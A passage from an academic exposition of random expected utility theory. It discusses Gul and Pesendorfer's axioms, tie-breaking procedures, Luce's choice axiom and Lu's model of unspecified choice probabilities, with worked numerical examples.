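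The rule that is not extreme gives the lowest lottery probability 1/2 and divides the other half among the remaining lotteries, in proportion to each one's distance from the next lower lottery. From {0, 0.5, 1}, people choose 0.5 with probability 1/4, although it is a mixture of the other two. In the rule that is not linear, the probabilities depend on where the menu lies between zero and one. For instance, people might choose the highest lottery with a probability equal to its value. They would then choose the higher lottery from {0.2, 0.8} 80 percent of the time. Mixing both lotteries evenly with 0 gives {0.1, 0.4}, from which they would choose the higher one only 40 percent of the time.

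The rule that is not mixture continuous needs three prizes, because with two prizes the other three axioms already fix the single number p, and mixture continuity follows. Here the prizes are the book, the ticket and the wine. Half of the time, a person ranks lotteries by the chance of the book minus the chance of the ticket, and breaks ties in favor of the higher chance of the book. The other half of the time, the person does the same with the book and the ticket swapped. But if all the lotteries in the menu lie on one line, the person chooses each end with probability one half.

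Let D contain (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), and let D′ contain (3/8, 3/8, 1/4) and (1/8, 1/8, 3/4). With a weight of one tenth on D, the mixed menu has these four lotteries:

| Book | Ticket | Wine | Book minus ticket | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3875 | 0.3625 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 1/2 |
| 0.3625 | 0.3875 | 0.25 | −0.025 | 1/2 |
| 0.1625 | 0.1375 | 0.70 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.1375 | 0.1625 | 0.70 | −0.025 | 0 |

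Someone who favours the book has two lotteries tied for the highest difference, 0.025, and takes the one with the higher chance of the book. Someone who favours the ticket does the equivalent. The two lotteries close to (1/8, 1/8, 3/4) are therefore chosen with probability zero, as they are for any positive weight on D. At weight zero only D′ remains. Its two lotteries lie on a line, so the probability of choosing (1/8, 1/8, 3/4) jumps from zero to one half.

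This person is indifferent between the two lotteries in D′ under both rankings, but breaks the tie differently when D′ stands alone than when it is part of a larger mixture. Each of the four rules can look reasonable in a single menu, and only comparing menus shows that no distribution of tastes could produce it.

### Conditions for options that are not lotteries

For options without structure, older tests also characterise random utility exactly. In the supplement, Gul and Pesendorfer adapt two of these tests to lotteries and prove that each is equivalent to their four axioms combined.

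McFadden and Richter's test, known as the axiom of revealed stochastic preference, caps the total probability of a list of choices at the largest number of them that a single utility function could make. Border (2007), in *Introductory notes on stochastic rationality*, applies it to the cycle in which people choose x over y, y over z and z over x, each with probability α. A single utility function can make at most two of these choices, so α cannot exceed 2/3. The same argument applied to the reversed cycle shows that α cannot be below 1/3. For every α from 1/3 to 2/3, some distribution over rankings fits the choices.

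Monotonicity is a special case of this axiom. To derive it, we list the choice of x from a menu D and the choice of each lottery other than x from D without y. If x is a utility function's only best lottery in D, it remains so after we remove y. So one utility function can make at most one of the listed choices, and the axiom requires their probabilities to sum to at most one. Hence the probability of choosing x from D cannot exceed the probability of choosing it from the smaller menu.

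The axiom is hard to check because it involves so many lists. Stoye points out that with finitely many options, a finite set of inequalities is enough, but finding that set is generally computationally prohibitive. Border suggests using a linear program to find a distribution over rankings that fits the data directly. This shows whether the model fits but gives little insight into what kind of behaviour would violate it.

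The other adapted condition is Clark's 1995 coherency axiom, which builds on Bruno de Finetti's work on probability. A bet on x in D costs ρ(x,D) dollars and pays one dollar if x is among the best lotteries in D under the drawn utility function. Coherency requires that any package of such bets, bought or sold, has a price of at least zero if its total payoff is never negative. One such package is to buy the bet on x in a menu and sell the bet on x in a larger menu that contains it. Applying coherency to this package again yields monotonicity.

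Coherency has an advantage over the four axioms because it applies when we observe choices from only some menus. If the observed probabilities are coherent, some random utility function explains them. Each of the four axioms links particular menus, so we may be unable to test it if the data omit those menus. Gul and Pesendorfer reply that coherency is hard to test and to interpret as a statement about behaviour. An experimenter can, however, test monotonicity, linearity or extremeness with a few menus, and a violation shows which part of the theory has failed.

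The closest comparison is with Falmagne's inequalities, which are the same as Block and Marschak's. With three options, they require only monotonicity. In the earlier example, monotonicity alone limits y to 20 percent and z to 30 percent of the choices from all three options, which leaves at least half for x.

With four options the inequalities go further. One of them requires that adding an option to a small menu takes at least as much away from x as adding it to a larger one does. The following probabilities for sure prizes violate it:

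| Menu | Book | Ticket | Wine | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book, ticket | 1/4 | 3/4 | | |
| Book, ticket, wine | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | |
| Book, ticket, pen | 1/4 | 1/2 | | 1/4 |
| All four | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

These numbers are monotone, since no entry rises when the menu grows, but no distribution over rankings produces them. A quarter of people choose the book when the pen is missing, and nobody chooses it from all four, so a quarter would have to rank the pen first and the book second. By the same reasoning, another quarter would have to rank the wine first and the book second. The two groups can't overlap, because they have different first choices. So at least half of all people would have to prefer the book to the ticket, but only a quarter choose it when those are the only two options.

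McClellon proves that any monotone rule over finitely many options can be explained by a capacity over rankings, which is a weaker notion than a probability measure. A capacity gives a set of rankings at least as much weight as any of its subsets, but it need not be additive. In the table, the rankings with the book above the ticket and the wine have weight 1/4, and so do those with the book above the ticket and the pen. The two sets overlap only in the rankings with the book on top, which have weight zero. A probability measure would therefore give their union weight 1/2, but a capacity can give it 1/4.

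McClellon also uses capacities to argue that, of the four axioms, mixture continuity takes the place of the more complicated inequalities. McClellon claims that every monotone rule over sure prizes extends to a rule over lotteries that satisfies the other three axioms. The published proof of this general claim has a gap. It applies the capacity to menus of mixed lotteries without checking that the resulting probabilities sum to one, and they may not if the capacity is not additive.

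For the numbers in the table, however, we can construct an extension directly. Let a quarter of people want the highest possible chance of the wine, a quarter the lowest, a quarter the highest possible chance of the pen and a quarter the lowest. They settle ties by the highest chance of the ticket, then of the book, then of the wine. But if any of these groups is indifferent among all the lotteries in the menu, exactly one such group considers the book before the ticket. This rule gives the probabilities in the table, and it is monotone, linear and extreme.

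It fails mixture continuity. When the menu is {book, ticket}, all four groups are indifferent, and one of them takes the book. Mixing this menu with {wine, pen}, with a weight of 1 percent on the second menu, gives four lotteries. No group is indifferent among all four, and every group chooses one that gives the ticket with probability 99 percent. The book's share drops from a quarter to zero, however small the weight on {wine, pen}.

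Mixture continuity therefore adds testable content to the other axioms. No finite experiment could refute it on its own, because finitely many observations are always compatible with a very steep but continuous change. Combined with the other axioms, however, it implies all the inequalities for sure prizes, and an experiment with four prizes and a few menus could refute those. The supplement proves that a random choice rule over finitely many options satisfies Falmagne's inequalities if and only if we can extend it to lotteries in a way that satisfies all four axioms.

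The axioms for lotteries can be simpler because mixing lets an experimenter observe more. If the options are only a book, a ticket, some wine and a pen, the experimenter can't learn from any one menu how many people prefer both the book to the ticket and the wine to the pen. Any condition that makes the probabilities of such groups add up has to refer to them indirectly, through long sums over menus. With lotteries, every cone of utility functions is the set of tastes for which some lottery is best in some menu, so a condition that compares one menu with another is enough. However, the theorem assumes choice probabilities for all menus of lotteries, which is a much larger set.

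The theorem relies on mixing options, but the options need not involve risk. He and Natenzon (2024) extend the four postulates from lotteries to options described by lists of numbers, such as the measurable attributes of competing products, and use the result to distinguish two ways in which products can differ.

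## Breaking ties with a second utility function, and deterministic utility as a special case

Regularity excludes ordinary expected utility over three or more prizes, which is awkward for a theory meant to generalise it. In their supplement, Gul and Pesendorfer allow every measure μ and add a tie-breaking procedure. A person draws a pair of utility functions, u and v, and chooses the lottery in the menu that is best under u. If several lotteries tie, the person chooses whichever of them is best under v.

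Suppose the prizes are again a book, a concert ticket and a bottle of wine, and the person draws u = (1, 1, 0) and v = (−2, −1, 0). From the menu of sure prizes, this person takes the ticket, because the book and the ticket tie for best under u and the ticket is better than the book under v. The wine is best of all under v, but v matters only for lotteries that are already best under u. Even a small difference under u decides the choice, so with u = (1, 0.999, 0), the person takes the book whatever v is.

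The pair (u, v) is drawn from a joint probability measure η. Gul and Pesendorfer call η a tie-breaker for μ if the marginal distribution of u is μ and that of v is regular. The probability of choosing x from D is the probability that η assigns to the pairs that lead to x.

### Why v may depend on u

The procedure ends with a single lottery with probability one, whether or not u and v are independent. Since the distribution of v is regular, any two distinct lotteries have the same expected utility under v with probability zero. A menu contains only finitely many pairs of lotteries, so with probability one v gives every lottery in it a different value. Exactly one of the lotteries that maximize u is then best under v.

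Correlation between u and v can change behaviour, however. Suppose half of all people have u = (1, 1, 0), so they like the book and the ticket equally and prefer both to the wine. The other half have u = (−1, −1, 0), so they like the wine best and the other two equally. If v is uniform over all directions and independent of u, people choose the book, the ticket and the wine from the menu of sure prizes with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

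Now let v be uniform over the directions that favour the book over the ticket for the first half of the population, and uniform over the directions that favour the ticket for the second half. The distribution of v across the whole population is still uniform, but those who dislike the wine now always take the book, and the probabilities become 1/2, 0 and 1/2. When the menu contains only the book and the ticket, people choose each half of the time in both cases, so we could not tell the cases apart from that menu alone.

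### How much the tie-breaker can change

If x is the only best lottery in D under u, the person takes x whatever v is. And if the person takes x, then x must be one of the best lotteries under u. For every tie-breaker, therefore,

μ(N⁺(D,x)) ≤ ρ(x,D) ≤ μ(N(D,x))

When μ is regular, the two bounds are equal and v does not affect choice probabilities. The procedure then gives the same probabilities as the original rule, so it extends the earlier model.

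In the example where μ is uniform with probability one half and otherwise yields (1, 1, 0), the bounds are still 3/16 and 11/16 for the book and for the ticket, and the wine has probability exactly 1/8. If v is uniform and independent of u, half of the people who are indifferent between the book and the ticket take the book, so its probability is 3/16 + 1/4 = 7/16. The ticket also has probability 7/16, and the three probabilities now sum to one.

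The choice probabilities can change with the tie-breaker. Suppose that v is uniform over the directions that favour the book over the ticket with probability q, and otherwise uniform over the directions that favour the ticket. The probability of choosing the book is then 3/16 + q/2, which takes every value from 3/16 at q = 0 to 11/16 at q = 1. The two probabilities sum to 7/8, so the probability of choosing the ticket is 11/16 − q/2.

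The upper bound is not always attainable. Suppose we add the lottery that gives the book or the ticket with equal chances. It ties for best under (1, 1, 0), so its bounds are 0 and 1/2. But its value under v is halfway between those of the book and the ticket, so it can be best only if v is indifferent between them, which has probability zero. Every tie-breaker therefore gives this lottery probability zero.

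The bounds also show how much tie-breaking can affect choices in a population. In the group of 200 people, the 60 who care only about average winnings are indifferent between two lotteries with the same average. Suppose that 80 of the other 140 prefer the riskier lottery and 60 prefer the safer one. The expected share choosing the riskier lottery is then between 40 and 70 percent, and it is 55 percent with a fair tie-breaker.

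### Ordinary expected utility with a fair tie-breaker

Gul and Pesendorfer consider three prizes and a measure that puts probability one on a single utility function u that is not indifferent among all the prizes. They break ties with a second utility function v, drawn uniformly over all directions and independently of u. If the menu has a unique best lottery under u, the person chooses it for certain. Otherwise, the best lotteries lie on a line segment perpendicular to u, and the person chooses each end of the segment with probability one half.

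For example, suppose the prizes are 100 dollars, 40 dollars and nothing, and the person always has u = (1, 0.6, 0). As before, x = (0.42, 0.2, 0.38) and y = (0.18, 0.6, 0.22) both have expected utility 0.54. So does the lottery halfway between them, z = (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The person prefers x to y under v when

0.24·v₁ − 0.4·v₂ > 0

This condition describes a half-plane, which has probability 1/2 under the uniform measure. The person therefore chooses x and y from {x, y, z} with probability 1/2 each and never chooses z. If the menu also contains 40 dollars for certain, which is worth 0.6, the person always takes the 40 dollars. If the added option is instead the lottery that certainly pays nothing, the probabilities do not change.

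The even split doesn't depend on the convention that gives the last prize utility zero, although that convention did affect how often people chose the wine. Any distribution that gives opposite half-planes through the origin equal probability also produces an even split. Other distributions can produce uneven splits, but with three prizes the split must be the same in every tied menu. When u is fixed, all segments of equally good lotteries are parallel, so the same half-plane of v determines which end the person chooses. Someone who chooses the riskier of two equally good lotteries 70 percent of the time in one menu must therefore do so in every such menu.

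With four prizes, the best lotteries under a fixed u can fill a flat polygon, and only its corners are chosen with positive probability. Suppose a person likes a book, a ticket and a pen equally and prefers all of them to the wine. If the tie-breaking utility v is uniform and independent of u, this person chooses each of the three with probability 1/3. Adding lotteries over these three prizes doesn't change those probabilities, because the new lotteries lie in the triangle whose corners are the three prizes and aren't corners themselves.

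In the extreme case of complete indifference, u = (0, 0, 0), every lottery in every menu is best under u, so v alone determines the choice. If v is uniform, a person with this u chooses the book, the ticket and the wine from the menu of sure prizes with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. A person with no indifference and a uniform u has the same choice probabilities.

### When one fixed v is enough

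The definition of a tie-breaker requires v to be random, because a fixed v is not regular with three or more prizes. But if u is fixed and there are three prizes, one fixed v can break every tie. Suppose a person maximizes average winnings and breaks ties by choosing the lottery with the higher chance of 100 dollars. Two lotteries with the same average and the same chance of 100 dollars also have the same chance of 40 dollars, so they are the same lottery. The only requirement is that v not point in the same direction as u or the opposite one, since it would then tie wherever u does.

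A random v can reproduce this behaviour exactly. The fixed v favours the same end of every tied segment, and so does every v in one half-plane of directions. A uniform distribution over those directions is regular and gives the same choices.

With four prizes, a fixed v no longer breaks every tie. Suppose the prizes are 30, 20, 10 and 0 dollars, and the person again maximizes average winnings and breaks ties by the chance of the highest prize. The person is then undecided between 10 dollars for certain and a coin flip between 20 dollars and nothing, because both lotteries pay 10 dollars on average and neither can pay 30. A third criterion, such as the chance of 20 dollars, would settle all the remaining ties, and each additional prize requires one more criterion. If v is instead random with a regular distribution, a single v is enough for any number of prizes. The two lotteries above, for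 example, tie only if 20 dollars is worth exactly twice as much as 10 under v, which has probability zero.

This limits the procedure's usefulness for finite populations. If each of the 200 people has a fixed v as well as a fixed u, the distribution of v puts positive probability on single utility functions, so it is not regular, and with four or more prizes some ties may remain. The problem does not arise if people draw a new v for each choice, which is plausible if v represents a passing whim but less so if it represents a settled secondary taste.

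### Tie-breaking preserves the axioms

Gul and Pesendorfer show in Theorem S1 that every tie-breaker leads to exactly one random choice rule, which is monotone, linear, extreme and mixture continuous. The rule is unique because the procedure almost surely ends with a single lottery.

Monotonicity and linearity hold because the earlier arguments for a regular measure apply to each stage. Extremeness depends only on the regularity of v. If a mixture survives the first stage, so do its components, and the mixture wins the second stage only if its components also tie under v.

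Mixture continuity also follows as before, because for any given u and v, the choice from a mixture of D and D′ is the mixture of the choices from D and from D′. The person in the earlier example violated mixture continuity by breaking ties differently when all the lotteries lay on one line, which someone who uses the same v for every menu cannot do.

Theorem S2 concerns the measure μ instead of the tie-breaker. It includes the earlier result that only regular measures are compatible with exactly one random choice rule. It adds that every measure is compatible with at least one, because v can be drawn from the volume measure, which is regular, independently of u.

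If μ is not regular, some pair of lotteries x and y ties with a positive probability t. If the tie-breaking utility function v has the volume measure, x receives half of t, and if that measure is restricted to the utility functions that favour x, x receives all of t. The supplement gives the two resulting probabilities of choosing x as 1/2 and 1, which is correct only if the tie is certain. In general the two probabilities differ by t/2, which is enough to prove the theorem.

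### The defence of regularity

Tie-broken choices satisfy all four axioms, so by the representation theorem some regular measure produces the same choice probabilities in every menu, without any ties. This is Theorem S3, and the supplement calls such a measure a dilation of the original one. In the example with probabilities 7/16, 7/16 and 1/8, a dilation moves the mass on (1, 1, 0) to tastes immediately on either side of it, and the resulting measure is not countably additive.

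Gul and Pesendorfer think this justifies assuming regularity, and in one respect they are right. A regular measure can explain any choice probabilities that a non-regular measure with a tie-breaker can explain. Ordinary expected utility therefore becomes a special case of their model once we specify how the person breaks ties.

However, the theorem applies only if people break ties as if they were maximizing a second expected-utility function. Someone who picks at random with equal probability whenever three lotteries are equally good chooses x, y and z from the earlier menu with probability 1/3 each. This violates extremeness because z is a mixture of x and y, so no regular measure can produce these probabilities. The same is true of people who choose z to hedge. Such behaviour is not obviously irrational, since the person loses nothing by it. Piermont (2022), in *Disentangling strict and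 weak choice in random expected utility models*, studies rules that favour mixtures in this way.

The equivalence also covers only choices, not welfare. Taking away the ticket harms a person who sometimes slightly prefers it to the book, but not a person who is indifferent between the two. Replacing the non-regular measure with its dilation loses this difference.

### Tie-breakers in models with more than one stage

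The welfare difference is central to Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*. In their model, a person first chooses a menu and later chooses a lottery from it, as when someone picks a restaurant and then a dish. The person has finitely many possible tastes, which the model calls states. State s occurs with probability μ(s) and comes with a utility function U_s and its own tie-breaking distribution τ_s. The probability of choosing x from D is

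ρ(x,D) = Σ μ(s)·τ_s({v : x is best under v among the lotteries in D that are best under U_s})

where the sum is over all states. A finite set of tastes is never regular with three or more prizes, so the model needs tie-breakers. Because each state has its own τ_s, they may be correlated with tastes.

Ahn and Sarver ask when people correctly anticipate their later choices. One condition is that if adding an option makes a menu strictly more attractive, people sometimes choose that option. The converse, that adding an option people sometimes choose makes the menu strictly more attractive, fails if two options are identical, because a person may pick the second one half of the time without caring whether it is there.

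Ahn and Sarver deal with ties by changing the options slightly. If the person still chooses an option with positive probability after any sufficiently small change to it and to the rest of the menu, they require that adding the option make the menu strictly more attractive. Suppose someone always likes the book and the ticket equally. If we replace the ticket with a 99 percent chance of the ticket and a 1 percent chance of the wine, this person always takes the book, so they chose the ticket only because of a tie. If the person strictly prefers the ticket on some days, they will still take it on those days after a small enough change. Ahn and Sarver prove that both conditions hold exactly when a single set of states, probabilities and utility functions explains the choice of menu and the choice from it.

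In *Supplement to "Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice"* (2013), Ahn and Sarver show that a random choice rule comes from finitely many tastes, with a tie-breaker for each, exactly when it satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's four axioms and one more. The additional axiom, which again uses small changes, requires a number K such that every menu has a suitable subset of at most K lotteries. For every lottery outside the subset, arbitrarily small changes to it and to the subset must be enough to ensure that people never choose the changed lottery over the changed subset. The axiom doesn't simply limit the number of chosen lotteries, because a person with a single utility function over four prizes may choose each of a hundred lotteries with positive probability if they are all corners of one polygon of equally good lotteries.

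Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, extend this approach to choices over several periods, in which today's choice can affect tomorrow's menu. They call a tie-breaker "proper" instead of "regular", since they use "Regularity" for what Gul and Pesendorfer call monotonicity. They also require the tie-breakers in different periods to be independent, given everything a person privately knows about their tastes by the end. In each period, tie-breaking may depend on a person's private information about tastes only if the person has that information by then.

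Past choices should help predict later ones only through what they reveal about tastes. Suppose customers are indifferent between two brands today and again tomorrow, and each breaks ties with a second utility function v that is equally likely to favor either brand. If they draw v independently each day, half of those who buy the first brand today buy it again tomorrow. If each customer keeps the same v, all of them buy it again, and they appear perfectly loyal to a brand even though they are indifferent.

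In Duraj (2018), *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, people's beliefs about the world vary as well as their tastes, and the observer sees both their choices and what eventually happens. Tie-breakers may depend on a person's current beliefs and tastes but not on the actual state of the world. In one of Duraj's examples, an employer decides whether to hire an applicant, tosses a fair coin when indifferent, and later learns whether the new employee succeeded. If the employer is always indifferent and half of all applicants would succeed, then half of those hired with a fair coin succeed. If the coin instead landed on "hire" only for applicants who would succeed, every hire would succeed, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the employer could recognise talent.

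Some more recent work drops the second utility function. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) studies people who receive private information, choose from a menu and expect others to judge the choice with hindsight. For each menu and belief, a "tie-breaking kernel" distributes probability among the best options in any way. It may favour mixtures, and it may differ between menus. The bounds still hold because the kernel can divide only the probability of a tie, and they are enough for Cheung and Wang to find the distribution of beliefs from choices between two options.

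But kernels that vary freely between menus do not guarantee the four axioms. For example, someone with a fixed utility function could always take x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}. Adding z then raises the probability of choosing y from zero to one, so the rule is not monotone and Theorem S3 doesn't apply. The defence of regularity therefore relies on the requirement that v be the same kind of function as u and not depend on the menu.

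### Luce's choice axiom as consistent tie-breaking

A tie-breaking procedure also underlies the choice axiom that Luce proposed in the 1950s, though the axiom was not originally about ties. It states that the probability of choosing an option from a large menu equals the probability of choosing something from a smaller menu within it, multiplied by the probability of choosing the option from that smaller menu. Luce also assumed that people choose each option in any pair with positive probability. Together, the axiom and this assumption imply the logit formula, in which every option has a positive weight and its choice probability is its share of the menu's total weight.

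Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, drop the assumption of positive probabilities but keep the axiom. They prove that a random choice rule satisfies the axiom if and only if people first find the best options under one fixed preference and then choose among these by the logit formula. Suppose a person likes the book and the ticket equally, prefers both to the wine, and gives the book a weight of 3 and the ticket a weight of 1. From all three, the person chooses the book with probability 3/4 and the ticket with probability 1/4. Without the book, the person always chooses the ticket. The axiom holds because the probability of choosing the ticket from all three (1/4) equals the probability of choosing something other than the book (1/4) times the probability of choosing the ticket when the book is removed (1).

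The same formula describes the limit of a model in which each option has a fixed value plus a random error, as all the errors are scaled down towards zero. In the limit, an error can no longer reverse a strict preference, but it still decides between options with exactly the same value. If the errors have the distribution that produces the logit model and their averages differ between options, the weights in the formula reflect those averages. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe them as biases that affect only the choice among equally good options.

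For lotteries, this way of breaking ties conflicts with Gul and Pesendorfer's. Luce's weights are all positive, so a person with a fixed utility function would sometimes choose z from {x, y, z}, which violates extremeness. Conversely, the fair tie-breaker violates Luce's axiom. With a uniform v, the person chooses x from {x, y, z} half the time and never chooses z, but chooses z from {x, z} half the time. Under the axiom, z would have probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 in the larger menu.

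## Leaving ties unbroken: unspecified probabilities and sets of best options

A tie-breaker is an assumption about what people do when they are indifferent, and expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer one tie-breaker to another. Two models avoid this assumption. Lu (2015), in *Random Choice and Private Information*, leaves the choice probabilities of tied options unspecified, so the model makes fewer predictions. Lin assumes that an observer sees the whole set of best options, which requires data that people seldom provide.

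### Unspecified probabilities

Ordinary expected utility theory does not determine which of two equally good options a person takes. Lu argues that a theory of random choice should treat ties the same way. If two options always have the same utility, the model gives the combined probability that people choose one or the other, but not how that probability is split between them. The analyst therefore does not have to explain choices that lie outside the theory, and deterministic choice becomes a special case of random choice.

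In Lu's setting tastes are fixed and beliefs vary, because people receive private information about an uncertain state of the world. The options are acts, and an act specifies a lottery for each possible state. Suppose that tomorrow will be either rainy or dry and that the only prizes are a book, with utility one, and nothing, with utility zero. An act is then a pair of numbers (f₁, f₂), the chance of winning the book if it rains and the chance if it stays dry. Someone who thinks rain has probability q values the act at

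q·f₁ + (1 − q)·f₂

The measure μ is now over beliefs instead of utility functions, and the probability of choosing an act is the probability of drawing a belief under which it is best. The value of an act is linear in q, so ties arise much as they do for lotteries. For example, someone with q = 0.4 is indifferent between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.3) because both are worth 0.5.

Lu leaves some sets of acts without a probability, and the sets that have one are called measurable. If two acts tie, every measurable set that contains one also contains the other. The whole menu is always measurable because the person has to choose something from it. For a non-measurable set, Lu uses the outer measure, which is the probability of the smallest measurable set that contains it.

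One of Lu's examples has two states, two prizes and a person who is certain that the first state will occur (in terms of the weather, that it will rain). This person ranks acts by f₁ alone, so the acts (0.6, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.9) tie. A measurable set contains either all the acts with a given f₁ or none of them, so in the menu of these two acts the only measurable sets are the empty set and the menu itself. Each act has outer measure one. If we add (0.5, 1), the new act has outer measure zero, and the other two still have outer measure one. These outer measures are equivalent to a deterministic preference for acts with higher f₁, with indifference between acts with equal f₁.

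The example also shows a drawback of leaving ties unbroken. The act (0.6, 0.9) offers the same chance of the book as (0.6, 0.2) if it rains and a much better chance if it doesn't. Even people who are sure of rain would probably take it, since they give up nothing for the extra chance. A tie-breaker can capture this preference with a second belief that gives dry weather some probability, but Lu's model leaves the choice unspecified.

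The analyst also has to know which acts tie, because in Lu's definition a random choice rule includes the list of measurable sets. Suppose that 60 percent of people take one of two acts and 40 percent take the other. They may be indifferent, or their beliefs may differ, and we cannot tell which from the percentages alone. It would help to raise the less popular act's chance of the book by one percentage point in both states. Everyone should then take that act if the two were tied, but its share should rise only a little if beliefs vary smoothly.

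### Ties with probability zero or one

Lu weakens Gul and Pesendorfer's regularity condition, calling a measure regular if any two acts tie with probability zero or one. A measure concentrated on a single belief always meets the weaker condition, since any two acts either tie under that belief or do not.

*Supplement to "Random Choice and Private Information"* (2016) applies the same zero-or-one condition to a more general model in which both beliefs and tastes vary. If there is only one state, acts are lotteries, and the model becomes random expected utility with the weaker form of regularity. It then allows the population in which nobody cares about the colour of a mug and the values of a mug and a pen vary smoothly. In that population, two lotteries tie with probability one if they differ only in how they divide the chance of a mug between the colours, and with probability zero otherwise.

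Suppose that 70 percent of draws favour a mug over the pen. The smallest measurable set that contains the red mug is the pair of mugs, so the red mug has outer measure 0.7, as does the blue mug. The pen has probability 0.3. These three numbers sum to 1.7, but only the pen's is a choice probability. Each mug's 0.7 is an upper limit on the share of people who take it. The formula μ(N(D,x)) gives the same three numbers, so Lu can keep the formula and interpret its results differently.

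The weaker condition requires every hyperplane through the origin to have probability zero or one, where the stronger form of regularity requires zero. It allows exactly those measures that put probability one on some linear subspace and are regular in Gul and Pesendorfer's sense within it. This subspace is the intersection of all the hyperplanes with probability one. Finitely many of them are enough to produce it, since each one that matters lowers the dimension, so the subspace also has probability one. Every other hyperplane has probability zero, which makes the measure regular within the subspace. The proof in Lu's supplement uses the same idea, removing the directions along which acts tie and applying Gul and Pesendorfer's theorem to what remains.

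With three money prizes and people who prefer more money to less, this means that either no single taste has positive probability or everyone has the same taste.

A population with two types shows why nothing in between is possible. Suppose half of all people think rain has probability 0.4 and half think it has probability 0.7, and they choose between the acts (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.3). The first group is indifferent, and the second prefers (0.8, 0.3), which is worth 0.65 to them. The recipe gives (0.5, 0.5) a value of 1/2 and (0.8, 0.3) a value of 1. But if both acts are measurable, the two values must sum to one, and if neither is, both outer measures must be one, so no choice of measurable sets produces 1/2 and 1.

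The same difficulty arises for any two different probabilities of rain, p and r. We can find two acts whose chances of the book differ by a small multiple of (1 − p, −p). These acts tie for people who believe p, but their values differ by the same multiple of r − p for people who believe r. As Lu notes, a regular measure therefore cannot have several mass points. By the same argument, it cannot combine one mass point with a smooth distribution over other beliefs.

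This restriction is serious for the population interpretation. Lu's model covers each of two people with different fixed beliefs separately, but not a population made up of both. Deterministic theory handles such a pair easily by specifying which options are best for each person, so the parallel between the two theories is less close than Lu's argument suggests. Cheung and Wang avoid the restriction because their tie-breaking kernels can divide a tie of any probability. They also drop Lu's requirement that a single list of measurable sets apply to all menus.

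The regularity condition did not change between the 2015 manuscript and publication in *Econometrica*. The abstract of *Random Choice and Private Information* (2016) repeats the claim that random choice fully identifies private information, and its supplement defines regularity by the same two probabilities, zero and one. *Random ambiguity* (Lu, 2021) uses the condition again for people who hold a set of beliefs and judge each act by the belief under which it does worst. In that paper, two tied options each have outer measure one.

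### Why the beliefs are unique

Lu's first theorem compares two models, each with a regular measure over beliefs and a fixed taste. If they give the same values for every menu of two acts, they do so for every menu. Their measures over beliefs are then identical, and one utility function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so both represent the same taste.

The proof resembles the one Lin gives for money prizes, but it compares each act with a range of "test acts", which give the same lottery in every state. Consider an act that gives the book if it rains and nothing otherwise. Its value to a person is q, that person's probability of rain. A test act that gives the book with chance t, whatever the weather, is worth t. The shares of people who choose the bet on rain over the test act, for all t from zero to one, therefore give the distribution of q. Suppose, as in one of Lu's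 examples, that q has the density 6q(1 − q). Then 27/32 of people, about 84 percent, prefer the bet on rain to a 25 percent chance of the book, and half prefer it to a 50 percent chance.

With more than two states, choices between an act and the test acts give the distribution of that act's expected utility, which is a weighted sum of the states' probabilities. Lu uses Laplace transforms to show that the distributions for all acts together determine μ.

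Beliefs can still be identified when the choice probabilities at ties are unspecified. If everyone thinks rain has probability 0.4, the bet on rain has outer measure one against every test act with t up to 0.4, and zero against every test act above that. At exactly 0.4 the acts tie and people may divide between them in any proportion, but the drop from one to zero still identifies their belief. The theorem does require a utility function that is not constant. Someone who is indifferent among all prizes is also indifferent among all acts, so their choices reveal nothing about their beliefs, and according to the supplement, uniqueness would then fail.

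### Fewer predictions

The main objection to leaving probabilities unspecified is that the model then rules out less behaviour. Suppose a shop sells red mugs to 60 percent of its customers, blue mugs to 10 percent and pens to 30 percent. When the pens run out, 20 percent buy a red mug and 80 percent a blue one. Under any tie-breaker of Gul and Pesendorfer's kind, choices are monotone, so the share buying red mugs cannot fall when the pens run out. Lu's model allows both sets of figures if the customers do not care about colour.

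Lu regards this as an advantage, because the analyst is free to explain such data in other ways, perhaps by the shop having moved the blue mugs to the front. Whether that is a good defence depends on the source of the tie. If the analyst has left colour out of the description of the prizes, the theory gives no basis for predicting which colour people take. But in the weather example, where one act is better than the other in a state that the person has ruled out, Lu's model fails to make an obvious prediction.

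The model still restricts how people choose between groups of tied options. Lu proves that adding an option that ties with an existing one leaves the values of all the existing options unchanged. If 70 percent of customers choose a red mug and 30 percent a pen, then 30 percent must still choose the pen when the shop adds a blue mug that ties with the red one. The logit formula violates this requirement, since with weights of 7 for each mug and 3 for the pen, the pen's share would drop from 30 percent to 3/17, or about 18 percent.

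### The set of best options as the observation

Ties that occur some of the time require a different description of choice. Suppose that, instead of a single chosen lottery, we record every lottery that is best under the drawn utility function. A random choice correspondence assigns to each menu D and each set of lotteries A the probability ρ(A,D) that A is the full set of best lotteries in D. Only nonempty subsets of D can have positive probability, and for each menu the probabilities sum to one. A measure μ explains the correspondence if

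ρ(A,D) = μ({u : A is exactly the set of best lotteries in D under u})

This works for every measure μ, regular or not. Each utility function has exactly one set of best lotteries in a given menu, so it counts towards exactly one of the probabilities.

In the running example, half the mass of μ is uniform over directions and half is on (1, 1, 0), and the menu consists of the three sure prizes. The uniform half produces no ties, so it contributes only to the single-prize sets. The other half goes to the set containing the book and the ticket.

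| Full set of best prizes | Probability |
|---|---|
| Book only | 3/16 |
| Ticket only | 3/16 |
| Wine only | 1/8 |
| Book and ticket | 1/2 |

The probabilities sum to one, and we can still recover the recipe's figures from them. The book belongs to two of the sets in the table, and their probabilities add up to 11/16, which is μ(N(D, book)). The set containing only the book has probability μ(N⁺(D, book)). If we add a lottery that gives the book or the ticket with equal chances, the set of three tied options has probability 1/2 and the other probabilities stay the same.

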